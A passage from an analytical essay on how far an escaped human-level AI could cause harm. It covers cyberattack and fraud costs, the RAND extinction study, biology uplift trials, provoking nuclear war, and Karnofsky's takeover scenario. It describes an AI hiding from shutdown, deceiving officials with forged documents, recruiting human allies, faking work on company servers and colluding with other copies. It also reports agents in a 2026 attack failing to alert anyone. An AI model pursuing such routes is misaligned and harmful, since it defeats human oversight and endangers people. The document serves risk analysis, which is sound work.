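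An escaped system that relied on its own research would stay human-level for much longer. At a tenth of a laboratory's pace, it would need ten years for a stage that takes the laboratory one, and for most of that decade its opponents would have far better AI. But a capable system would be unlikely to rely on its own research if it could download better models for free. It would then pass human level a few months after the laboratories released models that had done so, or sooner if it could steal them. The assumption that the escaped system is human-level therefore probably holds for a year or two after an escape, and for longer only if people stop publishing stronger weights and guard the ones they keep.

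## How much damage attacks on computer networks could do

Until it obtained a much better model, an escaped system would probably do most of its damage through cyberattacks and fraud. Both can be done remotely and divided easily among copies of the system, and people have committed them long enough to leave a record of the costs. The most expensive cyberattack so far did about $10 billion of damage, roughly 0.01% of what the world produces in a year.

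### What past attacks and failures cost

Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware in June 2017 to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices, and it reached foreign companies through their Ukrainian branches. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, but its makers had no way to unlock the files. WannaCry, a ransomware worm, had spread around the world six weeks earlier and disrupted 80 of the trusts that run England's hospitals. The most expensive failure came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*).

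| Event | Cost | Duration | Deaths | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | £92 million for England's health service | Spread for hours, disrupted hospitals for about a week | No measured rise in England | A researcher found and activated a kill switch the same evening |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | $10 billion worldwide | Ten days to several weeks | None confirmed | Companies wiped and reinstalled their machines |
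| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $15 billion worldwide | Hours for most hospital services, over two days for 8% | None confirmed | Staff repaired each machine by hand |

The WannaCry figure is a British government estimate quoted in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019). The CrowdStrike figure comes from the head of the insurer Parametrix, as reported by Neowin. The recovery times come from *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which found disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals.

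NotPetya is the best case for seeing how far the damage from a cyberattack spreads. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) adds up the losses of eight large companies it hit and their trading partners. The eight reported direct costs of about $1.8 billion. Their customers lost another $7.3 billion, mostly where they had few alternative suppliers, but the customers' own customers suffered no significant loss. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, which took ten days. It worked largely by hand in the meantime, and its volume fell by only 20%. Maersk was also lucky that a power cut in Ghana had taken one machine offline before NotPetya could reach it, because that machine held the only surviving copy of a directory its network depended on.

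Deaths are harder to count than costs. Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in emergency-department deaths at the hospitals WannaCry infected, although those hospitals cancelled 13,500 appointments. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* did find that the attack was associated with a score about 7 points higher that year on an index of hospital deaths. If 100 on that index means the expected number, as is usual, the difference equals nearly four weeks of normal deaths. A week of disruption could hardly have killed that many, so the hospitals with neglected computers probably had other problems too. Cyberattacks do sometimes kill, however. After a 2024 ransomware attack on a London laboratory company, a hospital found that a delayed blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

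Fraud costs more in an ordinary year than any of these events. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, and worldwide estimates run to trillions of dollars, though they rely heavily on guesses about unreported crime. South-East Asia's scam compounds are a better guide to what an escaped system might steal. The United States Institute of Peace estimated in 2024 that gangs in the Mekong countries take about $44 billion a year with a few hundred thousand workers, or somewhat over $100,000 per worker. An escaped system with 0.01% of the world's AI chips would have the working hours of 14,000 to 70,000 people, and at $100,000 per worker it would steal $1.4 billion to $7 billion a year.

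That would pay the system's $26 million rent many times over, if it could launder the money. With 1% of the chips, the same calculation gives $140 billion to $700 billion, but the system would need several times as many victims as the Mekong gangs have found, while banks and police were looking for it. Even the larger figure would amount to an enormous crime wave rather than a collapse.

### How good AI attackers are

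*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Their safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave them a head start. Attacking industrial control systems, which run machinery such as pumps and turbines, is a separate skill. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on such a system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

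Real products are still a harder test. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any at the highest level.

Defenders have AI too, but Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that attackers can use it more freely for now. An attacking agent can tell whether it has got in, and it loses little if it fails. A defending agent has no equally clear sign of success, and its mistakes can take down the system it is protecting, so companies want a person to approve each step, which slows the defence. Martin (2026) reported this argument in September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, and noted that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates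 but attacks had not yet risen comparably.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's finding that AI-assisted attacks had grown since September, as criminals combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models. However, the attackers used no new kind of weakness, and defenders could easily detect them. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, but warned that later tools might be harder to detect.

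Defenders can get better tools than most criminals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that a model offered to approved security firms answered 95% of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual restrictions answered 1.5%. An escaped system could retrain its own weights to remove such restrictions, so defenders would have less of an advantage over it.

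AI also finds flaws that people can then fix. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But a fix helps only where somebody installs it, and none of the English health organisations that WannaCry affected had installed Microsoft's. AI will therefore probably widen the security gap between well-run organisations and the rest, which include many hospitals and water companies.

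### Payments and power

In November 2026 several large systems failed within days of each other. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) lists a Microsoft failure that disrupted email worldwide, a network fault that stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, and problems at JPMorgan Chase. The US government found no sign that the failures were linked or caused by an attack, and Whittaker (2026) writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that large outages almost never turn out to be attacks. The failures still show how a fault at one supplier can stop work at thousands of organisations. Microsoft's failure came partly from a defect in an earlier fix, the kind of self-inflicted damage that worries Chismon.

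Banks are among the suppliers that matter most. Customers affected by the NotPetya attack kept operating by borrowing, and Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) warns that the damage could have been much worse if the attack had also hit banks. MBA NewsLink's *New York Fed Warns of Financial System ‘Pre-Mortem’ Cyber Risk* describes a model in which disabling any one of the five most active American banks affects 38% of the payments network on average.

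In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which attackers disrupt a major payments system. Lloyd's estimated that the world economy would lose $3.5 trillion over five years, or $16 trillion in the most severe version. These losses are roughly 0.6% and 3% of world output over that period.

In an earlier Lloyd's scenario, from 2015, malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and 93 million people lose power, some for a day and others for weeks. The cost is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, and some people die as safety systems and water pumps fail. Lloyd's sells insurance against such events and deliberately chose severe cases, so these figures are better read as upper estimates than as forecasts. Real attacks on power grids have been far smaller. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000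 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours by operating the equipment manually.

### Why the damage tends to stay limited

Most cyberattacks damage data and software, which people can restore from copies, and leave ships, hospitals and factories physically intact. Attackers also reveal their methods by using them. Once a worm has spread, security firms can study it, and the next worm has to exploit a different weakness. A human-level AI could keep looking for new weaknesses, but defenders would be looking for them too, with more computing power.

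The variety of targets also limits damage. The CrowdStrike update crashed so many machines because they all ran the same program, yet it affected less than 1% of Windows devices. Attacks meant to damage machinery are harder to repeat, because each power station or water works has its own equipment and layout, which attackers have to study. Human groups rarely have enough skilled people to do that at hundreds of sites. An escaped AI running thousands of copies of itself might be able to, so AI weakens this limit more than the other usual ones.

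An escaped system would have a further reason for restraint because it would need the network and electricity itself. The backup generators at its data centres would need fuel deliveries if a power cut lasted more than a few days, and it could not pay its rent without banks. It could avoid these problems by attacking only countries where it has no important hardware. It might also accept the loss, as several of the July agents did, if it valued some goal above its own survival.

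### What could remove those limits

Simultaneous attacks would remove much of the help that victims now get from organisations that weren't attacked. Maersk's customers could look for other shipping companies, and London's ambulances could drive to hospitals that WannaCry hadn't infected. Providing such help already strains those organisations. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links an attack on one hospital group to disruptions at neighbouring emergency departments. If an attack closed every hospital in a region, patients would have nowhere nearby to go. Ten attacks like NotPetya in a single week would do more than ten times the damage of one, because victims would also compete for the same repair staff and spare machines.

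Repeated attacks could prevent recovery. If an attacker always returns after a victim has recovered, the share of victims out of action at any time is:

share out of action = repair time ÷ (repair time + working time before the next attack)

*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average disruption to a hospital after a successful attack at more than 24 days. If each hospital were successfully attacked again a year after recovering, about 6% of hospitals would be disrupted at any time. If the gap were 30 days, 44% would be. The United States has around 6,000 hospitals, so keeping 44% of them disrupted would take about 110 successful attacks a day. A system with 0.01% of the world's AI chips could spend more than 600 hours of work on each attack.

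So a lack of labour would not stop the campaign. The calculation assumes that hospitals don't adapt, but after the second or third attack many would disconnect their systems and go back to paper. They would then work badly but continuously. The greater risk is that a long campaign would exhaust the people doing the repairs, and it could continue for as long as the escaped system survived.

Replacing destroyed equipment takes longer than restoring lost data. Cyberattacks can break machines. Around 2010, the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to ruin about a thousand centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In power grids, people worry most about large transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities. Manufacturers build these to order, typically in two to four years, and utilities keep few spares. If attackers ruined hundreds at once,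 some areas could be short of power for years. But the attackers would have to defeat many different protection systems, some of which have no network connection, and nobody has done anything close to that.

Hurricane Maria caused a very long power cut in Puerto Rico in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the following February, about 0.09% of the population. The same rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths. Some of the Puerto Rican deaths came from the storm itself, so that figure is too high for a power cut alone. But ships brought the island food, fuel and generators from a mainland that still had power, and much less help would be available for each person in a national failure.

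William Graham and Peter Pry, who had led a congressional commission on electromagnetic pulses, gave Congress a far higher figure in 2017, warning that a year without power nationwide could kill up to 90% of Americans through hunger, disease and social collapse. They published no detailed model to support this figure, and such a model would probably have to assume that almost nobody repairs anything for a year.

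The reasoning about food and water is sound, though. City shops hold only a few days' food, and water stops flowing when pumps lose power. People can survive for months without banking or email but only a few days without clean water. Deaths would depend mainly on how quickly governments restored pumping and food transport, which need only a small part of the normal electricity supply. An attacker who repeatedly attacked those systems would do far more harm than one who attacked whatever was easiest.

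On the scale used here, a single attack like NotPetya falls below a national disaster, despite its cost. A system with 0.01% of the world's AI chips could plausibly cause a national disaster if it kept attacking hospitals, payments and water in one country, and perhaps in several. A global catastrophe would require long failures of power, food and water across many large countries at once. A system with much more compute and a long time to prepare unnoticed could conceivably cause that, but no past attack has come close. Unless the attacks set off nuclear weapons, even a catastrophe on that scale would leave survivors who could rebuild, including hundreds of millions of people who already get their food and water without a power grid.

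## Whether an escaped system could kill nearly everyone

A system trying to kill everyone would need a weapon that also reached people who live without a power grid. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the weapons experts usually mention, such as biological and chemical ones, but it is not obvious that any of them could kill eight billion people.

Three RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, studied this question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Vermeer, who also wrote the RAND paper on last-resort measures, summarised it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American.

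### Three ways to attempt it

The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use each of three dangers often called existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) to kill every human being. A collapse that left survivors did not count. They considered whether an AI could succeed and set aside whether it would want to.

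The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to disprove. A scenario can be a serious danger without being a conclusive one, so failing to find a conclusive one would not be very reassuring.

Nuclear weapons were the weakest of the three. The team expects some people would survive even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Most of the deaths would come from hunger, as smoke blocked sunlight and crops failed. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, cites one estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, which would leave about 3 billion alive. It also cites another group's model that produces much less smoke. The team's finding depends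 on the size of today's arsenals, though, and the world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s.

Pathogens worried the RAND team more. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994%, far more than any natural disease has. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the 1918 influenza killed 1% to 5% of the world's population, and the epidemics that followed European colonists killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. But the team thought engineered pathogens could probably approach complete lethality. They could not determine whether such pathogens were likely to cause extinction, and would not rule it out.

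The strongest limit on a pathogen is that people can isolate themselves from it. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept infected ships away, and nobody there died of the influenza. Officials in neighbouring Western Samoa let one land, and about a fifth of the population died. An attacker would have to reach every community that had closed its borders, after the whole world knew what was happening. Even without AI, expert estimates of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Snyder-Beattie and Millett call it "extremely low", while Ord puts it at 1 in 30 over the next century.

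The team did not think ordinary climate change could kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth cool enough to live. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that this is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team added that they could not see how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

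Hiding such a project would be very difficult. In 2018 scientists discovered from air samples that somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. If a secret stockpile of 300 megatons leaked 0.01% a year, it would release 30,000 tonnes annually.

So Vermeer's summary, that extinction would be very hard to bring about, is fair. But the study did not confirm the hypothesis as firmly as the summary might suggest, since the researchers did not rule out one route and accepted another as physically possible. They also considered each route mostly by itself, though they point out that an attacker could combine several, and then no single route would need to kill everyone.

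### Four abilities

The team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had four things: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems that would kill people, the ability to persuade or deceive people while it stayed hidden, and the ability to keep running when nobody was left to maintain it.

A system capable of killing nearly everyone would not necessarily aim to. We have assumed that the escaped system has harmful aims, but those could be theft or blackmail rather than extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how an AI indifferent to people could kill them all by reshaping the environment for its own purposes. That would take industry on a planetary scale, which a system in rented data centres does not have. A person who obtained the weights could retrain the system to pursue extinction, but very few people want literally everyone dead. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo,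 which attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s, planned to spare its own several thousand members.

Human-level skill does supply most of what a system needs to deceive people. A system that can pose as hundreds of freelancers can also pose as an employer, and with more copies it can manage more staff. But every accomplice is a risk. Suppose each one has a 1% chance per year of giving the plan away:

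chance that the plan stays secret for a year = 0.99^(number of accomplices)

If each accomplice independently had a 1% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that nobody did would be 90% with 10 accomplices, 37% with 100, and below 1% with 500. People who believed they worked for an ordinary company could reveal less, so the system would prefer to keep them ignorant. It would still have to fool suppliers, inspectors and neighbours for as long as the project lasted, and copies of the system that shared a blind spot would all make the same mistake.

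An escaped AI would need people or machines to act for it in the physical world. The RAND team thought a biological attack would require people's help or generally capable robots. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that an AI would not have to wait for robots, since it could hire or persuade people. That seems right, because hiring people is one of the easier things for a human-level system to do. But it doesn't show how much those people could achieve under the AI's direction, which researchers have tested most in biology.

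### What AI adds in a laboratory

AI already does better than most experts on written tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's model scored about 61% on a virology test where the baseline for human experts is 21.6%, though the testers found no sudden jump over earlier models. AI also helps novices with biology problems they can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet.

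In a real laboratory, the advantage almost disappeared. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model how scientists build a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Only 5.2% of those with AI finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Because so few finished, the researchers also pooled results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might not have helped at all.

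Many readers concluded that the novices lacked practical skill, which no amount of text can supply. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found another reason: the models often gave them wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to how much current models would help.

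*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more to existential risk, and will come first. Results on help for experts are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's tests of the next version, in which expert teams had 16 hours to produce work that graders thought would otherwise take 15 working days. No team's work has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model was bad at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the company's higher danger level, but doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning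 of a model passing that level.

Automation has not removed the need for people either. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and operate the instruments. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and fixed some of its breakdowns. Its demonstrations did not involve living cells.

In nearly all these tests, a person was in charge and AI helped. An escaped system would instead make the plan and hire people to carry it out. The 2025 trial suggests that unskilled people would usually fail, at least with the models of that time. Skilled people would do better, but they are also the most likely to realise what they are making. A human-level system would have to overcome that problem many times. The evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest that one could, but models are improving quickly enough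 that this may soon change.

### Who would keep the machines running

Human-level skill helps least with the last of the four abilities. The RAND team points out that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. Power stations and their backup generators need operators and fuel.

A cautious system could prepare by setting up solar panels and batteries, which might keep a small data centre running for years, but its chips would gradually fail. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed each year, and half would have failed in seven or eight years. Many of those faults probably needed only a restart, so real chips would last longer, but they would still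 run out because the system would have no way to make more.

To survive indefinitely, the system would need mines, factories and power plants that run without people. About 3.6 billion people work today. An AI would not need farms, schools or hospitals, so suppose it could maintain itself with 1% of that work. It would still need machines able to replace 36 million people in every kind of manual job, including repairing the machines themselves. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, most of which repeat one task in one place until a person reprograms them.

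This could change. RAND has warned elsewhere that a software update might one day put millions of general-purpose robots under a hostile AI's control, although RAND thinks that ordinary security practices, properly applied, could reduce the danger. People would have to build those robots first, and a human-level system that waited for them would probably wait longer than the year or two for which it stays comparable with the best AI.

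Most escaped systems would therefore have a strong reason to keep human industry going, since for now only people can provide the electricity and spare parts they need. A system would not have this reason if it wanted human extinction for its own sake or, like some of the July agents, did not put its own survival first.

A system that expected people to find and delete it might also decide that it had nothing to lose. It would still usually gain more by threatening a catastrophe than by causing one, since a government has to survive to hand over money or chips. But the threat might be real, and a catastrophe could then follow if people refused the demands or if an accident set it off.

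Depending on people also makes it harder for a system that wants to kill everyone to succeed. According to Vermeer, killing everyone would require further attacks after society had begun to collapse, because isolated groups would still be alive. A system that relied on the power grid would stop working at about that point. A system with enough industry of its own to keep running would already have escaped most of the limits of a human-level system in rented data centres. A system could conceivably fall between these cases, with a few years of its own power and enough drones or vehicles to search for survivors, but it would have to build all of this in secret, alongside the weapon.

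### Provoking a war

An escaped system might avoid much of this work by getting governments to fight each other with weapons they already own. The RAND study considers three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. Deception suits a human-level system best, because it needs no physical access and, if it works, human crews would launch the weapons themselves.

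A hoax telephone call has already brought India and Pakistan closer to war. In November 2008, during the attacks on Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister rang Pakistan's president and threatened war, according to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*. Pakistan put its air force on high alert, but no war followed. A human-level AI could imitate a minister's voice, forge supporting documents and have other copies of itself spread the same story through journalists and junior officials.

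Governments do check warnings, however. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. RAND researchers concluded that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to calm crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and institutions and human oversight add further protection. This is a reasonable reading of the past, but nobody then was deliberately trying to defeat all those protections at once.

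Copies would let the system try repeatedly to start a war. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 50 independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of starting one. But the attempts wouldn't be independent. After one forgery was exposed, officials would call each other to check the next, and a few failures might make them harder to fool.

Provoking a war is probably easier than building a weapon, and it may be the most plausible way for a human-level system to cause a global catastrophe. It is unlikely to cause extinction, since even a war between Russia and the United States would probably leave billions of people alive. Such a war would also destroy or cut off many of the data centres the system depended on. A war between India and Pakistan would spare most of them, but could still kill more than 2 billion people, according to one estimate cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh. The survivors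 would be less able to deal with other threats, including an AI still at large. But the system would have little control over how a war went, so it could not count on a result that helped it.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

The human population can recover from a very small number of survivors if they live close enough together to have children. A group of 5,000 that grew by 1% a year would reach 8 billion in about 1,400 years, and a group of 800,000 would take a little over 900. Populations grew far more slowly before modern medicine and farming, and at 0.1% a year the same recoveries would take about 14,000 and 9,000 years.

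Survivors would be vulnerable while they recovered. The RAND report warns that there could be a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving population, because it would be much less able to withstand another disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in any year. If survivors of a collapse were a hundred times more vulnerable than that, the chance would be about 1 in 8,700 a year. Over 1,400 years that adds up to 15%, and over 14,000 years to 80%. The factor of a hundred is only a guess, and the totals are too high because people would become safer as their numbers grew. But a slow recovery would still be much more dangerous than a fast one.

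Whether survivors would rebuild civilisation is harder to predict than whether their population would recover. Farming began separately in several parts of the world, so survivors would probably farm again even if they had forgotten how. Industry began only once, in a country with plenty of coal near the surface, and miners have since taken much of the coal that is easiest to reach. But survivors would have libraries and ruined cities full of refined metal. With these advantages, recovery seems more likely than not after a collapse that left hundreds of thousands of people alive. If their descendants never recovered, the collapse would count as existential even though the species survived.

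All this assumes that the survivors face only nature. If the escaped system were still running and hostile, it could prevent them from rebuilding without finding them all.

### Whether extinction is the right test

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection is that the RAND team asked the wrong question. An AI that wanted power would not need to kill everyone, any more than human conquerors do. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the country surrendered. Once an AI had control, the Observatory argues, it could kill people by any method and at any pace. In reply to a reader, the author adds that there would be "no hurry", since the AI would have billions of years.

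The objection is correct about what counts as existential, so the RAND team's findings on extinction cannot settle the wider question. Its point about time also matters, because permanent control would remove most of the obstacles described here. The system could make people build the robots that would later replace them, and nobody could hide on an island for ever. However, patience helps only a system that already has permanent control, and the Observatory does not show how a human-level system would get it. One reader complained that the objection unfairly changes the question, since the RAND team had deliberately limited its study to extinction.

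Rotterdam is a weaker example than it looks. German bombing killed about 43,000 people in Britain in 1940 and 1941, or 0.09% of the population, but Britain did not surrender. The Dutch gave up because the German army was already in their country and had threatened to bomb Utrecht next. An escaped system would have no army. And the occupation lasted only five years, until other countries' armies ended it. This also supports the Observatory, though, because humanity as a whole would have no outside ally to free it unless other AI systems were still on its side.

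The reply also objects that the RAND team was trying to guess the plans of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. This is a good argument against using the study to dismiss the risk from superintelligence, but it applies much less to a human-level system. Such a system could invent something the researchers missed, as a clever person might, but it would mostly have to choose from methods that skilled people can already imagine and check.

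## Whether escaped systems could take control from people for good

If AI systems permanently took control from people, it would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives the most detailed account of how human-level systems might do this. The essay leaves aside why AIs would attack people, and it relies heavily on the assumption that they would all work together if they did.

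### A headquarters and human allies

Most hostile AIs would run in a few large clusters of servers, which people could attack or switch off once they realised what was happening. To avoid this, the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers, do research and build machines without anybody being able to stop them.

Escaped AIs would get land and servers through people. They could deceive or blackmail them, offer them valuable inventions, or honestly promise to treat them well once AIs were in charge. These allies would buy the land and rent the servers in their own names, so officials would see an ordinary human business. AIs already working for a company might instead fake evidence of useful work while using its servers for themselves. They might also defend some territory directly if they operated enough military drones, or persuade a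 government to protect it.

The headquarters would then expand as it earned money. Eventually it would have enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. People might know that the AIs there wanted independence and had broken some laws, yet still disagree about how dangerous they were. Meanwhile the AIs would break into computers around the world and get manufacturers to build robots with hidden back doors. Once the AIs at the headquarters were strong enough to attack, AIs elsewhere would join them.

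The early steps, such as recruiting accomplices and renting buildings, are realistic for a human-level system, since criminals do both all the time. Conquerors have also relied on local allies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital two years later, aided by tens of thousands of warriors from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Many of those allies ended up as subjects of Spain.

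But Cortés also had steel, horses and reinforcements, and smallpox killed a large part of the city's population before it fell. An escaped human-level system would have no such advantage over governments whose AI was at least as capable. It would have to rely on divisions between people, which are common. A government at war or under sanctions might well shelter a system that offered it money and skilled labour. But that government would also control the system's electricity, so the system would depend on the government rather than control it until it had power stations and guards of its own.

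### Karnofsky's replies to sceptics

A common objection is that AIs have no bodies. Karnofsky answers that they could use human allies and remote-controlled machines, and asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Those humans could steal, spy and sabotage, but they could not hold a city unless people on Earth held it for them, and those people could change sides. Lacking a body is therefore a much bigger handicap for keeping control than for doing damage.

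People could also unplug the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs but thinks a large population of them would find some way to become safe from shutdown. He offers little argument for this. A small escaped system can probably hide for years, and a heavily armed one might deter an attack, but a system growing from the first into the second has to pass through a stage where it is big enough to notice and still too weak to defend itself. Karnofsky suggests that AIs at this stage could pose as a human business, spread across several sites and perhaps go underground. These tactics might work against a distracted government but would be much less likely to work against one that already knew a model had escaped.

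Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI and will keep each other in check. Karnofsky thinks this does not help if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate, because the outcome then depends on the total resources of AIs compared with those of humans. His conclusion follows if the AIs coordinate, but the objection disputes whether they would.

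Sceptics also expect warning signs. Karnofsky agrees, but points out that civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, and still break out quickly once people see a chance to act together and win. IST's two 2025 exercises on a loss of control at a leading laboratory give his pessimism some support, because monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

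There is reason, however, to expect early, clumsy takeover attempts. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI facing deletion might sensibly gamble on a takeover with little chance of success, and that others might overestimate their abilities. It quotes Toby Ord's point that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. Failed attempts would alert people while the systems were still weak. An escaped copy has no replacement date, so it could be more patient, although it would fall further behind the laboratories while it waited.

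### Whether other AIs would join in

The AIs that people have deployed matter far more to the outcome than the ones that escape. Suppose an escaped system got 1% of the world's AI chips. If every other AI stayed loyal to its owner, AIs on the human side would outnumber the escaped system's copies 99 to 1, assuming they all needed similar hardware. If half of those AIs joined the escaped system, the two sides would be about equal. The recruits would also bring passwords, jobs inside companies and perhaps control of weapons, which the escaped system could otherwise spend years trying to get.

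Even doubts about other AIs' loyalty would help the attacker. Karnofsky notes that people could shut down any AIs they caught cooperating with the headquarters, but would then struggle to get useful work from their own servers and robots. An army that switched off its drones because it no longer trusted them would lose the use of them, even if none had defected.

The July 2026 attack is some evidence that AIs might join in. None of the 1,200 agents on the message board is known to have alerted a person. If each had independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none would was about six in a million. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggests in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that this is because copies of one model with similar instructions are almost a single person, so if one decides to join a conspiracy, the rest probably will too.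 Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who worries that AI systems are better than humans at coordinating and much faster.

But those agents were nearly all copies of one model, and they were all trying to pass the same test. An escaped system would have to win over other companies' models, whose goals might conflict with its own. Readers of Karnofsky's essay raised this objection. One answer was that AIs with different goals could still form a coalition if each expected to gain, as people do. Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the essay's scope, but that he would be extremely nervous if the AIs' failure to cooperate were the main thing protecting us.

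Another reader raised a harder problem for the AIs, which is that they would struggle to trust each other. An AI that receives an invitation to rebel cannot easily tell whether it comes from another AI or from its owner's security team. A company could send its models thousands of fake invitations and retrain any that accepted. If AIs found a reliable way to prove their intentions to each other, such as inspecting each other's internal workings, people could probably use the same method to check on them. This makes a secret alliance between different companies' models much less likely than a conspiracy among copies of one model, since copies may not need proof to trust each other.

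So the world is safer if it doesn't rely on one model for everything. Patel argues that open models could help, because a model with a separate origin might be more likely to report a conspiracy. In the same interview, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, doubts that open models could keep the leading ones in check, because they would be so much less capable. Having several leading laboratories use their different models to check one another's work would avoid that problem, but competing companies have little reason to allow it.

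### Power that comes from position

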